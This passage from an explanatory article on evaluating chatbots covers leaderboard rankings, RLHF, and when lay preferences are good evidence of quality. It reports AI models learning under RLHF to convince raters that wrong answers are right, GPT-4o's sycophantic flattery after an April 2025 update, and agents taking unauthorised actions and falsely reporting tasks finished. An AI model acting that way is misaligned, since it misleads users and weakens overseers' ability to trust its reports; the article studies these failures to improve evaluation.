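In 2026 Arena also added two measures that go beyond users' votes, according to its *Product Changelog*. In July it introduced rankings by reward models, which are programs trained on millions of the site's votes to predict people's preferences. These rankings are quicker to produce, but a program trained on the votes of people who favour long answers will probably favour them too. In October the site added an index of how AI agents behave, which covers unauthorised actions and false reports that a task is finished. A user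 who sees only the agent's final message could easily miss both.

According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, Scale AI's rival leaderboard also adjusts for length and formatting, and additionally for how long an answer takes to load.

### When preferences become a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect people's choices between answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. If people can't tell a correct answer from one that merely looks correct, this training rewards both.

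Hosking and colleagues saw an early hint of the problem. Answers from Llama 2, which had gone through this kind of training, sounded more assertive than answers from Cohere's Command that people rated equally good. But the two models differed in many other ways, so this is weak evidence that the training made the difference.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) tested models before and after RLHF. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer to a programming problem or a question about a long passage was correct. The researchers knew the right answers.

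After RLHF, the models convinced people more often that their answers were right but did not solve more of the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. People would catch more errors if they had an hour to test a program instead of the study's time limit, but most chatbot users don't spend an hour checking an answer.

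OpenAI had a related problem with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. After an update on 25 April 2025, users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

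Before the release, users who tried the new version in a comparison test seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because the user test and its other tests looked good, and later called this the wrong decision. A favourable user test can therefore miss a fault that becomes obvious within days of release. Several changes happened at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the fault.

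### Is pleasing the user a legitimate goal?

Users' preferences still matter, because people use chatbots for their own purposes, and an expert can't decide for them whether an explanation was clear or a letter sounded like them. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 51 mostly technical users, 86% of whom had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested. They most often said that tests failed to measure how well a model fitted their style and way of working.

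When the same people judged answers themselves, 92% looked for correctness and 59% for clarity. The person with the blood-pressure tablets also wants a correct answer about whether the ibuprofen is safe, so if they choose E, they choose against their own interest. The case for respecting a preference is therefore strongest when the user would keep it after learning what an expert knows.

Timing also limits the defence, because people usually vote just after reading an answer, before they have tried the advice. A debt repayment plan may look excellent when they vote and fail six months later. The votes also exclude other people the answer affects, such as the sister in the birthday example, who has no say in whether the chatbot should call her uncaring.

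### When lay preference is good evidence of quality

How far to trust untrained raters depends mostly on what they can check before voting:

| What the answer offers | What lay votes can show | What else the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| A birthday message or a change of tone | Whether people like it | Usually nothing |
| An explanation of a familiar subject | Whether it is clear and, partly, whether it is right | A check of the facts |
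| A program or spreadsheet formula | Whether it works, if raters run it | Tests for rare cases and security |
| Medical or legal advice | Whether it is easy to follow | Specialists who judge whether it is right and complete |
| Emotional support | Whether it comforts people | Trained raters and, if possible, a later follow-up |

Even for a task that people can check, the evaluator should see whether the result holds among pairs of similar length and layout. Votes are also weaker evidence if a developer has trained or selected a model on the same kind of votes, because the model may have learned to please voters without improving in other ways. The evaluator can then ask new raters about something the training didn't reward directly, such as whether they could complete a task with the answer's help.

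A small test shows whether raters notice the errors that matter. The evaluator takes correct answers, has a specialist change one important fact in a copy of each, and asks raters which version is better. Raters who choose the correct version about half the time aren't detecting the errors. With 200 independent votes, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points.

The test should use mistakes that real models make, written in the same confident tone as the rest of the answer. Raters should have the same amount of time and the same web access as in the main study. Some of them will have read false medical or legal claims, so the evaluator should give them the correct information afterwards.
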